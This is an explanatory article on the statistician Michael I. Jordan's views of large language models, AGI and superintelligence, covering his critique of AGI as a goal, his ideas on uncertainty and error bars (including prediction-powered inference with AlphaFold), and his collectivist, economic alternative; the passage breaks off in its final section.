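# Michael I. Jordan on large language models, AGI and existential risk since 2022

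## Who is Michael I. Jordan, and what had he said about AI before ChatGPT?

Michael Irwin Jordan (born 1956) is an American statistician and machine-learning researcher. He is professor emeritus at the University of California, Berkeley, and a senior researcher in Paris at Inria, France's national institute for computer science. He helped invent methods that much of modern machine learning uses. For about a decade he has also argued that his field describes its work wrongly and pursues the wrong goal. That criticism reached a far larger audience after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but he had already made most of it by then.

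A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means one far more capable than any human at nearly everything. Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

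### A statistician among AI researchers

Jordan studied psychology, then mathematics, and took his doctorate in cognitive science at the University of California, San Diego, in 1985. One of his supervisors was the psychologist David Rumelhart, who a year later published, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, the best-known paper on backpropagation, the procedure neural networks still use to learn. It works backwards from an error in the output to find how much each connection contributed and how to adjust it. In a 2021 conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, transcribed in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), Jordan, who had worked next door, said that Rumelhart had reinvented the chain rule of calculus, in a form that control engineers had worked out in the 1960s with no interest in the brain. Hanson objected that Rumelhart had come to it from a quite different direction. Jordan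 agreed, but maintained that the method that lasted owed nothing to brain science.

Jordan taught at MIT from 1988 to 1998 and then at Berkeley. His students include Andrew Ng and David Blei. Yoshua Bengio, who now warns publicly about the dangers of advanced AI, was his postdoc.

Three pieces of work give an idea of what he did. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton proposed mixtures of experts. Several small networks each give their own answer f_i(x) to an input x, and a further network, the gate, gives each answer a weight g_i(x). The weights add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum

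y = g_1(x) f_1(x) + g_2(x) f_2(x) + … + g_n(x) f_n(x).

During training the gate learns which expert does best on which kind of input, and the experts specialise. Many current LLMs use a later version of this design, in which the gate switches on only a few experts at a time.

Latent Dirichlet allocation, which Blei, Ng and Jordan published in 2003, finds the topics in a collection of unlabelled documents. It assumes a simplified model of how each document is written. The writer first draws a mix of topics, say 70% genetics and 30% statistics. For each word, the writer then picks a topic according to that mix, and a word according to how often it appears in that topic. The algorithm infers the topics and each document's mix from the words alone.

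An exact calculation would have to sum over every way of assigning topics to words. For a document of 100 words and a model with 50 topics, that is 50^100 assignments, or about 10^170. Variational methods, which Jordan did much to develop in the 1990s, replace this sum with an optimisation problem that a computer can handle. They approximate the true probability distribution p by choosing, from a family of simpler distributions, the member q that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

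In April 2016, the journal *Science* reported that Semantic Scholar had ranked Jordan as the world's most influential computer scientist. The Allen Institute for AI had launched this search engine the previous November. According to EdTech Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Spotlights Academia's Dominant Player* (2016), it used machine learning to distinguish citations that inspired a whole paper from passing mentions. Of Jordan's 87,266 citations, 1,294 were "highly influential". Podcast hosts still introduce him with this result ten years later. The ranking measures how much other researchers built on his papers, not how well he predicts where a technology is going.

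Yet Jordan "has never thought of himself as an AI researcher", according to the notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026). Schrepel reports in a November 2026 podcast episode, *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, that Jordan never set out to study intelligence, and that his idea of why groups can do better than individuals comes mainly from economics and less from ant colonies.

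Part of the explanation is what he takes "AI" to mean. In a 2020 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Michael I. Jordan*, he described AI as the project of John McCarthy, who in the 1950s wanted to put thought into a computer and needed a name to distinguish his work from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Jordan called this a reasonable philosophical ambition, but the systems that companies were building took in data and produced decisions, using mathematics from statistics, optimisation and control theory. He complained to Hanson that people now filed Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation and Bradley Efron's work in statistics under AI, and asked whether they would have to suffer an "AI winter" too. He admired DeepMind's protein folding result but refused to call it AI, describing it as optimisation and biological knowledge put together by good engineers. By then he admitted that he had lost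 the argument over the word.

### The 2018 essay

Jordan made the case at length in "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", which he posted on Medium in April 2018 and published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2019. It opens with an example from prenatal ultrasound. Doctors were treating white spots near the heart of a fetus as a sign of Down syndrome, based on a British study from a decade earlier. The newer scanners had a finer resolution than those in the study, and Jordan suspected that many of the spots were noise. Parents were still using them to decide whether to have an invasive test that carried some risk of miscarriage. The problem was that no system kept track of where data came from and whether they still applied, not a lack of machine intelligence. Jordan thought that society was about to build thousands of systems with the same defect.

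He then separated the aims that the word "AI" lumps together:

- **Human-imitative AI** is his name for the 1950s aim of building machines that think like people.
- **Intelligence augmentation** uses computation and data to extend what people can do. A search engine extends memory, for example.
- **Intelligent infrastructure** is a web of computation, data and physical things that supports human life on a large scale, as in transport, medicine or commerce.

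Jordan claimed that success at imitating humans is neither necessary nor sufficient for the other two. He usually illustrates this with traffic. In *5 Q's for Michael I. Jordan*, an interview with Omaar from the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, he said that air traffic control works because the system as a whole can guarantee that planes will not hit each other, not because each plane is very clever. A planner who thinks only about how well a single vehicle copes alone will miss this. Jordan told Omaar that he objected to autonomy as the main goal but not to autonomous machines as such, and gave the inspection of nuclear disasters as a good use for them.

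Jordan wanted a new branch of engineering, modelled on chemical engineering. Before the 1930s and 1940s, chemists understood reactions in the laboratory, but nobody had general principles for building a factory. People built factories anyway, and some exploded. Chemical engineering developed alongside them, partly from their failures. In his view, machine learning is at the same stage. The statistics and algorithms exist, but the engineering is, as he told Fridman, "all ad hoc". The new field would also have to deal with people, so it would need the social sciences. The Computing Community Consortium (2018), an American body that promotes computing research, highlighted this part of the essay, along with his view that universities had an essential role because they could bring the disciplines together.

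Hanson answered with an essay, "AI: Nope, the revolution is here and this time it is the real thing". In the 2021 conversation, he argued that large neural networks show emergent properties that nobody could predict from their statistics, and that there is something "very biological" in how they organise themselves.

Shortly before this, Hanson had complained that nobody knew how these networks worked, and Jordan had said this bothered him less. He said that nearest-neighbour matching (which answers a new case by looking up the most similar old ones) would also find patterns nobody understood, given enough data. He cared more about what happens when such systems interact with people who have their own interests. When the conversation turned to the brain, he called that research wonderful but thought other things in the era were equally important. Hanson's argument is still relevant to Jordan's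 programme, because if scale produces abilities that nobody designed or foresaw, an engineer of planetary-scale systems has a reason to care about them too.

### Economics and error bars

Economics was the discipline that Jordan thought the field most lacked, and he put it in the title of his 2019 companion piece in the same journal, "Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics". He gave Omaar a simple example of why. A map application finds the fastest road to the airport and recommends it. If enough people use the application, it sends them all down that road, which is then no longer the fastest. Although the prediction was accurate for each driver, the advice was bad for them collectively because road space is scarce. A better system would find out who is in a hurry and who would happily take a slower route, which past data cannot fully reveal because what people want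 depends on the moment. Economists have long studied such problems.

Jordan's other recurring complaint was that many prediction systems had "no error bars", as he told Fridman, meaning they didn't show how far off an answer might be. He said he would not accept that he was about to have a heart attack because a neural network's output had passed 0.7. He would want to ask what-if questions and talk to a doctor about things nobody had considered when collecting the data.

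With Omaar, he used antibody tests to make a related point. Suppose 100 people in 10,000 have had a disease, and a test is right 95% of the time, both for people who have had it and for people who haven't. The test correctly flags 95 people and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. About five in six positive results are false, even though the test is "95% accurate".

By December 2021, Jordan was making a political argument as well as an economic one. In "How AI Fails Us", he and six co-authors, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political theorist Danielle Allen, argued that the vision of autonomous systems outperforming humans in one field after another was unproductive and dangerous, partly because it tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite. They offered Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project as better models.

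### What he said machines could not do

Some of Jordan's statements from these years are specific enough to compare with later events. In June 2018 he told *The New York Times* that "there is no real intelligence there" and that too much trust in "brute force algorithms" was misplaced (Lohr, 2018, *Is There a Smarter Path to Artificial Intelligence?*).

*Stop Calling Everything AI, Machine-Learning Pioneer Says* (Pretz, 2021), a profile of Jordan in The Institute, a magazine of the engineers' association IEEE, gives the essay's main claims about the systems then in use: they did not involve high-level reasoning or thought, did not form the kinds of semantic representations and inferences that humans can, and did not formulate and pursue long-term goals. Jordan also predicted that "for the foreseeable future" computers would fall short of people at abstract reasoning about real situations.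 Interviewed for the profile, he called talk of superintelligence fun but a distraction from building large systems that work and do not amplify inequities.

Jordan was bluntest about language when he spoke with Fridman in 2020. He said a program could fake a conversation by reusing old human sentences, but a computer with a deep understanding of language was "not going to happen", and neither were deeper aspects of intelligence. He seems to have meant within our lifetime. The automatic transcript reads "that can happen in our lifetime", but the sentences that follow only make sense with "can't". He put the larger dreams of AI 500 years away.

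A year later Hanson described meeting a Google team that had built an impressive translation system without knowing any linguistics. Jordan doubted that it would succeed in the real world, but Hanson pointed out that people were already using it.

Some of these claims are easier to check than others. One can test whether a machine can reason about a real situation or pursue a goal over days. "Deep understanding" is much harder to define, and because Jordan had already allowed for convincing mimicry, a fluent chatbot does not by itself refute him.

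His doubts also rested on how little anyone knows about the brain. In a 2014 IEEE Spectrum interview, *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*, he said scientists had "precious little idea" how learning takes place there, and he repeated the point to Fridman. This is a fair criticism of engineers who borrow words like "neuron", but it is a weaker basis for forecasting, because Jordan's own account of backpropagation shows that the field's most useful method was developed without that knowledge.

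### Statements since 2022

ChatGPT did not change his framework much. Five months after its release, he gave a Berkeley lecture under the title of the 2021 paper, with "and How Economics Can Help" added (CITRIS, *Michael I. Jordan on Economics in AI*, 2023). The announced lecture series also included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley colleague known for his warnings about AI. That year Jordan (2023) told a signal-processing conference, ICASSP, to think about collectives at least as much as about individual intelligence. In a lecture in Saudi Arabia, *An Alternative View on AI*, Jordan (2024) again said that intelligence lies in the overall system as much as in single agents. He set out this position in a July 2025 paper and lectured on it that October, with the admiring economics blogger who wrote *The Stat / Econ / Computer Science Interface* (2025) in the audience.

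| Date | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April 2023 | CITRIS lecture, Berkeley | How AI fails us, and how economics can help |
| June 2023 | ICASSP conference, plenary talk | Collectives as a goal for AI |
| July 2023 | CGTN, Chinese state broadcaster | The direction of AI |
| Autumn 2023 | *Berkeley Scientific Journal* | The direction of AI |
| 23 April 2024 | KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia | Collaborative learning, incentives and social welfare |
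| February 2025 | Conference in Paris | The direction of AI |
| July 2025 | Paper | "A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI" |
| August 2025 | Podcast | The direction of AI |
| 1 October 2025 | University lecture | The July 2025 paper |
| 21 May 2026 | Machine Learning Street Talk, podcast | Intelligence as collective |
| 4 October 2026 | *Libération*, French newspaper | The direction of AI |
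| October 2026 | London School of Economics | The direction of AI |
| 30 November 2026 | Scaling Theory, podcast | AI's "knowledge problem" |

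## What does Jordan think language models can and cannot do, and how does he explain their success?

Jordan rates LLMs highly as products but rejects most of the conclusions others draw from them. In July 2023, he described them in CGTN's *Expert* as a "powerful tool" with big limitations, and said that AI systems should be able to handle uncertainty and "what if" questions. That autumn, he told student interviewers in *Innovation at Intersections* (Potgieter, Palayur and Delaney, 2023) that the old dream of thought inside a computer had not come true, and that machine learning had succeeded instead.

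His praise has become warmer since then. In Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025), he still called the method "brute force" but said it worked better at this scale than one would have thought. In May 2026 he told Machine Learning Street Talk that the AI problem had been solved if it is defined as narrowly as the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's.

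In 2020 Jordan ruled out computers having a deep understanding of language. He has not taken that back, but he now treats the question of whether they understand as a distraction. His example is Amazon around 2000, where machine learning predicted which ships would run late and so helped to plan a supply chain that no human could follow. He said "Who cares?" about whether the system understood logistics.

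### An LLM as a collective artefact

*A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (Jordan, 2025) presents the main idea he has added since ChatGPT, that anyone who talks to an LLM is dealing indirectly with the vast number of people whose data, opinions and turns of phrase went into it. Suppose thousands of people have explained online how to get red wine out of a shirt, and they mostly agree but use different words. In training, the model learns what their explanations share, and it can then put that in new words. Because the answer reads as one fluent voice, it seems to come from one knowledgeable person.

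Jordan thinks comparing an LLM to a culture is just as valid as comparing it to a person. A culture also stores stories, opinions and abstractions, and even has a personality, but nobody mistakes it for an individual.

This is an analogy and not a theory, but it suggests that LLMs should do well where many people have written and agree, and badly where few have written anything. It fits some parts of training better than others. In 2026 Jordan still said of LLM builders that "all they're doing is predicting the next word", but developers now also train models by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, and reward the answers that a program can verify. People choose the problems and write the checks, but what a model learns this way does not come from agreement among writers.

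### Three kinds of uncertainty

Jordan's main technical complaint is that when an LLM states its confidence, it is only imitating people who write things like "I'm very sure" online. He told Schrepel in November 2026 that LLMs have no error bars and sound equally certain whatever you tell them.

The most familiar kind of uncertainty is sampling error, which comes from drawing a conclusion after seeing only part of the evidence. More data usually reduces it. One test of whether a model handles this uncertainty well is calibration. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

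Jordan cites a 2025 paper by Sun, Li and colleagues, *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, which tested five models, from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o1. They generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that were unlikely to be in the training data, and asked each model how likely its answer was to be correct. All five overestimated that likelihood, o1 by 20% and GPT-3.5 by 60%. Human participants got 66% of a sample of these questions right and expected to get 70%.

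So Jordan was right that people are better than these models at knowing when they are unsure. But when people were 100% confident, they were right 81% of the time, roughly the same as GPT-4o. The difference appeared on harder questions, where people's doubts brought their confidence closer to their actual accuracy, while the best models' confidence moved further from theirs.

Still, within each model, answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct, which is more than one would expect from mere imitation of how people talk. OpenAI also reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that before GPT-4 was trained to be an assistant, its probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and that they matched less closely afterwards. A next-word predictor can therefore learn good calibration, at least on familiar kinds of question.

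Sun and colleagues doubted that larger models would fix the problem, because the stronger models in their test lost accuracy faster as their confidence fell. But all five models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't conclude from the study how well the models of late 2026 estimate their own accuracy.

Their second experiment may matter more for Jordan's argument, because it measured what people do with the answers. When participants saw a model's answer and could revise their own, their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points. Their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, rose by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 if they also saw the model's stated confidence. Seeing that confidence did not significantly improve their accuracy.

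Statisticians can put error bars on a model's predictions without looking inside the model. In conformal prediction, they run the model on past cases with known answers, measure its errors, and use them to set a margin for new cases. Jordan likes the method, but it assumes that the new cases resemble the old ones closely enough for their order not to matter.

That assumption leads to his next complaint, about the age and origin of data. If a doctor gives a patient the survival odds for an operation and then mentions that the figures are ten years old, the patient should become less sure of them, but the usual formula for a confidence interval ignores the data's age. Jordan wants data to include a record of where and when it was collected, and wants the calculation to use that record. An LLM that searches the web can find newer figures and their dates, but it has no agreed rule for how much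 to widen the interval for older data.

Information asymmetry, in which one party knows something relevant that another does not, is harder to remove. An employer setting a wage does not know how good an applicant is, but the applicant does and may exaggerate. More data will not remove the asymmetry, because the applicant decides what to reveal. Airlines handle the same problem by offering several classes at different prices, so that travellers sort themselves by needs the airline cannot see. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have this kind of uncertainty. This is also part of Jordan's case against superintelligence as a goal.

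He adds that knowing the correct probability is not always enough to decide what to do. In a psychology experiment, a mouse learns that there is twice as much food on the left branch of a maze as on the right. A lone mouse should always go left, but real mice go left about two-thirds of the time, and people in similar situations do much the same. This habit makes sense when many mice share the food. With 300 mice, 200 portions on the left and 100 on the right, 100 mice go hungry if all of them go left. If each goes left with probability two-thirds, nearly all of them eat. Jordan finds it plausible that the habit evolved for this reason.

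### The AlphaFold example

Jordan's favourite example of missing error bars involves AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. He does not consider it an LLM, because its builders designed it for one set of problems. He uses it as an example because it is so accurate on average.

After a cell makes a protein, it often attaches small chemical groups to particular amino acids. Attaching a phosphate group is called phosphorylation. The biological question was whether phosphorylation is more common in intrinsically disordered regions, which are stretches of a protein that never settle into a fixed shape. Bludau, Willems and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The structural context of posttranslational modifications at a proteome-wide scale*, using AlphaFold's structures to predict which regions are disordered.

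The usual measure of such a link is the odds ratio. If μ₁ is the share of phosphorylated positions that are disordered, and μ₀ is the share among the other positions, then

odds ratio = [μ₁ / (1 − μ₁)] ÷ [μ₀ / (1 − μ₀)].

A value of 1 means there is no link. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, published in *Science*, Angelopoulos, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023) took 10,803 positions whose true disorder labels they knew. In each of 100 trials, they kept the labels for a random subset and hid the rest. They then compared what a researcher would conclude from the predictions alone, the few labels alone, and both together.

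Their method is easiest to see for a simple average, such as the share of positions that are disordered. Let Y be the true value at a position (1 if disordered, 0 if not) and f the prediction. There are N positions with predictions only, and a much smaller number n with both. The estimate is

(average of f over the N positions) − (average of f − Y over the n positions).

The second part measures how far the predictions run too high or too low. If the average prediction is 30%, and the labelled positions show that predictions run 8 points too high, the corrected estimate is 22%. Its 95% confidence interval is

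estimate ± 1.96 × √[Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N],

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With the labels alone it would be ± 1.96 × √[Var(Y)/n]. When N is very large, Var(f)/N almost disappears, and the combined interval is narrower as long as the prediction errors vary less than the true values do. For the odds ratio, the researchers do this separately for μ₁ and μ₀ and combine the results.

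The paper shows its intervals as a graph. Salerno's *Proteomics with AlphaFold*, a teaching module, gives figures from a re-analysis of essentially the same data with 500 labels:

| Evidence | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All the true labels | 2.13 | 1.92–2.37 |
| Predictions alone | 2.72 | 2.41–3.07 |
| 500 labels alone | 2.07 | 1.29–3.37 |
| 500 labels and the predictions | 2.27 | 1.64–3.15 |

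The interval from predictions alone is narrow and misses the true value of 2.13. The combined interval contains the true value and is about a quarter narrower than the one from labels alone. In the original paper, researchers needed 316 labels with the combined method to show that the odds ratio was above 1, and 799 without the predictions.

Jordan told Potgieter and colleagues that the predictions had left his team "very sure of ourselves, but we were very wrong". That is somewhat too strong in this case, because the predictions exaggerated the link but correctly showed that one existed.

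It is also unclear how much of the error came from AlphaFold. Jordan attributes the error to AlphaFold having probably seen few proteins of this kind in training, because they are hard to crystallise. But AlphaFold predicts shapes, and the researchers had to derive disorder from them. They calculated how exposed each position was, averaged this over its neighbours and converted the result into a probability. Salerno's module then counts a position as disordered if that probability is above 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.2, the predictions alone give an estimate of 2.24, with an interval (2.03–2.48) that does contain the true value. But without any labels, a researcher could not know which cutoff to trust.

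Jordan also told Machine Learning Street Talk that AlphaFold "doesn't give you out error bars". It does give a confidence score for each amino acid and an expected error for the distances between them, and Bludau and colleagues found it crucial to use both. But it doesn't give an error bar for the answer to a scientist's own question, which nobody had asked when DeepMind built it. Jordan's point is stronger in this form, and it applies just as well to a researcher who uses an LLM to sort thousands of documents and then counts the results.

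The correction works with any predictor, but it does not always reduce the number of labels needed. When Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated deforestation in the Amazon, good predictions cut that number from 35 to 21. With a cruder model, their method needed 40, more than using no predictions. In the protein study, with only 1,000 unlabelled positions, it needed 869 labels, compared with 652 without predictions. The labelled cases must also be a random sample of the population in question, or differ from it in a way the researcher can model. If scientists can measure only the easy cases, the correction will be wrong too, and a fair sample may be the hardest thing to get at the frontier of science.

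### Why scale worked

Jordan said in May 2026 that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its error, works at massive scale "more than we would've ever imagined". He expects neural networks to keep improving with size and thinks developers can fix the networks' weaknesses in certain areas.

Jordan differs from many colleagues over who deserves credit for LLMs. In his account, the ideas came from ordinary machine learning, and the new ingredient was human language in enormous quantities. People who worked 20 or 30 years ago supplied the methods and the means of collecting data, and billions of others supplied the text. Jordan belongs to that earlier generation, and he undersells later work such as the transformer, the network design behind modern LLMs, which Google researchers published only in 2017.

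He also rejects the argument that LLMs work so well because their builders have discovered how the brain works. He calls this "dubious" and says that neuroscientists regard artificial neural networks as a cartoon of the brain.

Jordan lists the ingredients of the models' success, but he does not quite explain why adding more of them kept producing new abilities, and he admits that he did not expect it to. He concedes that AI has no equivalent of Maxwell's equations, the laws on which electrical engineers build, and writes, "We are winging it." This is a reason to be careful with forecasts, including Jordan's, about what scale cannot do.

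A better model could refute some of Jordan's claims. If it gave well-calibrated answers to unfamiliar questions, his complaint about overconfidence would no longer hold, and if it regularly made discoveries, that would undermine his view of where LLMs are weak. But better performance could not refute his point that a model's text comes from billions of people. It also could not prove that researchers have understood the brain, which only neuroscience could establish, because a machine can produce the same results in a different way. Information asymmetry would shrink if models became better at predicting what people hide, but it would remain as long as people had reasons to hide things.

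### A test from mathematics

In May 2026, Jordan said that scientists want to know about new things "on the edge of knowledge", and that foundation models would be at their worst there. He also said that AI would make mathematicians faster but not put them out of business. Mathematics offers a way to test both claims.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Together with a separate geometry system, it reached silver-medal level. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary language.

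Olympiad problems are new to the contestants, but the people who set them already know the answers. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, also worked on unsolved problems. Its LLM proposes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones are the starting point for the next round.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known answer in about three quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

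Jordan's claim about the edge of knowledge is too broad. AlphaEvolve produced new constructions that nobody had written down, so a model could not have absorbed them or amplified writers' agreement about them.

His reasoning fails here because computers can easily and reliably reject mistakes in mathematics, so a model's calibration hardly matters. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 10,000. Without a computer check, that is useless, since a reader would face 9,999 bad proofs for every good one. If a computer checks the proofs, 30,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct proof, and the failures use only computing time.

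Jordan came close to this point in 2023 when discussing NowcastNet, a system he had worked on that forecasts extreme rainfall. He told Potgieter and colleagues that machine learning is good at filling gaps between cases it has seen but dangerous beyond them, unless it can rely on principles that hold everywhere, such as conservation of mass. The rules of logic also hold everywhere, and a proof checker enforces them.

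No computer can check in this way whether a stretch of protein is disordered or a new drug is safe. Someone has to measure it, and each wrong guess can waste months of laboratory work. Jordan's claim still applies here. Even with AlphaFold, his team needed 316 labels, down from 799. Programming falls in between, because a computer can test a program but cannot tell whether the tests cover what users need.

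His other claim, about mathematicians, is harder to judge. With AlphaEvolve, people chose the problems and wrote the tests that scored the answers, but the system found the new constructions, and mathematicians value that kind of discovery. We also can't tell from a list of solved problems whether universities will employ fewer mathematicians.

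## Why does Jordan reject AGI and superintelligence as goals, and what would he build instead?

Jordan has four objections to AGI and superintelligence as goals, which he tends to run together in interviews. He says that the terms are undefined and used for publicity, that imitating or replacing people is the wrong aim, that intelligence is partly social, and that no central system can know what people keep private or decide in the moment. The objections are independent of one another, and none requires AI progress to be slow. In May 2026 he told Machine Learning Street Talk that the systems might become even cleverer and that he was fine with that.

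### Is AGI only a publicity term?

In his July 2025 paper, Jordan called AGI an "amped-up term" for machines that surpass human cognitive abilities, "whatever that might mean". By May 2026 he was calling it "a PR term". In October he told Cerf (2026), in the *Libération* interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "AI" had not been enough for the industry, so it moved on to "AGI" and then "superintelligence".

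Jordan thinks companies promote superintelligence for commercial reasons. At a Paris conference in February 2025, he said the dream of superintelligence would first make a lot of money for the companies marketing it (HEC Paris, *Are We All Wrong About AI?*). The German AI researcher Kristian Kersting made a similar point, saying companies had made big investments that "have to pay off" (Barfield 2025, *Startups and academics clash*). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge gave Barfield a less cynical explanation, that people who are optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for these companies.

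Some researchers who want AGI as a target accept part of Jordan's criticism. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) concede that ambiguity about the term "fuels subjective claims". They propose dividing human cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and testing AI systems on each with tasks the systems have never seen. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks, to show what share of people a system outperforms on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone. Burnell and colleagues also want error bars on every score, which Jordan asks of AI systems generally. They acknowledge that several faculties, including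 social cognition, still lack good tests.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and measures this with a score from 0 to 100% that weights ten abilities equally. This is far more precise than Jordan allows, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this kind of definition does not state whether a system must act on its own or only answer prompts.

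Some people who share Jordan's irritation still want a test for AGI. *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, from DeepLearning.AI, the teaching company his former student Andrew Ng founded, says that AGI has become "a term of hype" and puts high-school students off certain subjects. It proposes checking whether a system can do work tasks as well as a person one might hire.

AGI forecasts still depend heavily on the definition. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and co-author of the Burnell paper, distinguishes minimal AGI, which handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, from full AGI, which covers the whole human range, up to creating new scientific theories. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. He would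 accept a system as minimal AGI if it passed all the typical tasks and expert teams with full access to it then searched for months without finding a weak spot.

Demis Hassabis, who runs the company where Legg works, now expects AGI within two to three years, Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, which sounds like Legg's full AGI, but he expects it years earlier than Legg does.

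So the term "AGI" can still hide a large disagreement, even within one company. But Jordan's complaint that nobody has defined AGI was stronger before 2025 than it is now, and a term can be useful for both publicity and measurement. Company forecasts have also been informative. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most groups underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Developments that the leaders predicted for six months ahead tended to take between six and 18 months.

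### Replacing people

Jordan also asks what the builders of AGI are trying to achieve, for example whether they want to displace teachers or make doctors better. He thinks they often have no answer beyond making something intelligent and letting it solve our problems. This objection would apply even if AGI were perfectly defined.

Hassabis has an answer, but it is close to the one Jordan objects to. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report, he sees the main value of AGI in speeding up scientific discovery, and the plan is to solve intelligence first and then everything else. If this works, nobody needs to list the uses in advance. A cure for a disease would be worth having even if the system that found it imitated a human scientist.

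Jordan wants technology to create jobs and help people with things they do badly, such as judging other people's intentions before starting a war. He also praises aircraft autopilots, which do most of the flying but let a human step in. Autopilots replace much of what pilots used to do, though, so his example concerns how people arrange the work around a machine, which could be done well or badly with a more capable machine too.

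The objection is more convincing when it is about financial incentives. Jordan notes that a music streaming platform has a strong incentive to replace musicians with generated songs. If a company profits from replacing people, a more general system lets it replace more of them, whatever the researchers intended.

### Ninety ducks on a lake

Jordan also argues that AGI's supporters look for intelligence in the wrong place, because people get much of it from living in groups. In the paper he goes further and calls markets themselves intelligent, because they make decisions, spread value and reduce uncertainty over long periods. A market lets a restaurant owner count on having tomatoes and build a business on them, whereas an owner who had to forage for them every morning could not promise pizza that evening.

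Jordan uses the example of the mice in the maze to argue that good decisions look different for a group. In the May 2026 interview, he used ducks instead. Suppose 90 ducks are on a lake, with 60 portions of grain on the left shore and 30 on the right, and each duck eats one portion. If all 90 go left, 30 ducks go hungry and 30 portions go to waste.

If each duck goes left with probability two-thirds, the split is still typically off by three or four ducks. Each extra duck on one side leaves a portion uneaten on the other, so about 86 of the 90 eat. Each shore has on average one portion per duck, so no duck can expect to gain much by changing its own odds. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

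Individually sensible choices can add up to a bad result, as when the map application sends every driver down the same road, or when ducks that are each excellent at maximising their own chances all go left. This gives Jordan an answer to an idea his interviewer attributed to Silicon Valley, that capable agents will automatically produce good economic behaviour.

The duck example does not show that groups beat central control, because a warden who sent 60 ducks left and 30 right would feed all 90. The random rule depends on every duck knowing the two-to-one ratio. If the grain swapped shores overnight, the same rule would feed only about 60. A single AI system advising all the ducks could divide them perfectly if its designers had considered the group. The ducks all want the same thing and have no secrets, so the example leaves out the main difficulty that Jordan sees for a central system.

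### What a central system cannot know

The difficulty is that some knowledge is private and momentary. Jordan said that when he walks through Copenhagen, he passes small markets whose goods and prices change constantly, and no amount of data can show what a particular person in the street is about to buy. He does not want a "God figure" at the top who designs a value function for everyone. At the Paris conference, he added that he does not want a model to know what is in his mind, because he wants to keep acting like a human being.

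In 1945, Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central economic planning. He argued that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it exists only at a particular time and place. Prices let people act on this knowledge without giving it all to a planner.

This is a good argument against a system that would run society from above by working out what everyone wants. Some people do promise roughly that from superintelligence, but none of the definitions of AGI above requires it. A system could match a well-educated adult, or outperform every surgeon, programmer and chemist, while knowing no more about strangers' private wishes than they do. When it needed to know, it could ask people or offer them a choice and see what they picked. It could also buy and sell in markets.

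Superintelligence does not require omniscience. Jordan's argument therefore implies limits on what such a system could do well, but it does not show that the system would be impossible to build or weak.

How much stays private also depends partly on how systems are designed. An AI assistant with access to someone's email and shopping accounts learns much that no planner in Hayek's time could have known. Jordan's objection that he doesn't want a system to know such things about him is therefore stronger than his claim that it can't, and addressing it requires rules about who may collect and sell which data.

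### Contracts that reward honesty

As an alternative, Jordan would combine three ways of thinking: computational thinking about algorithms, inferential thinking about what we can learn from data, and economic thinking about incentives. He says existing fields usually combine only two of these. Machine learning, for instance, combines the first two but mostly leaves out people's incentives to supply honest data.

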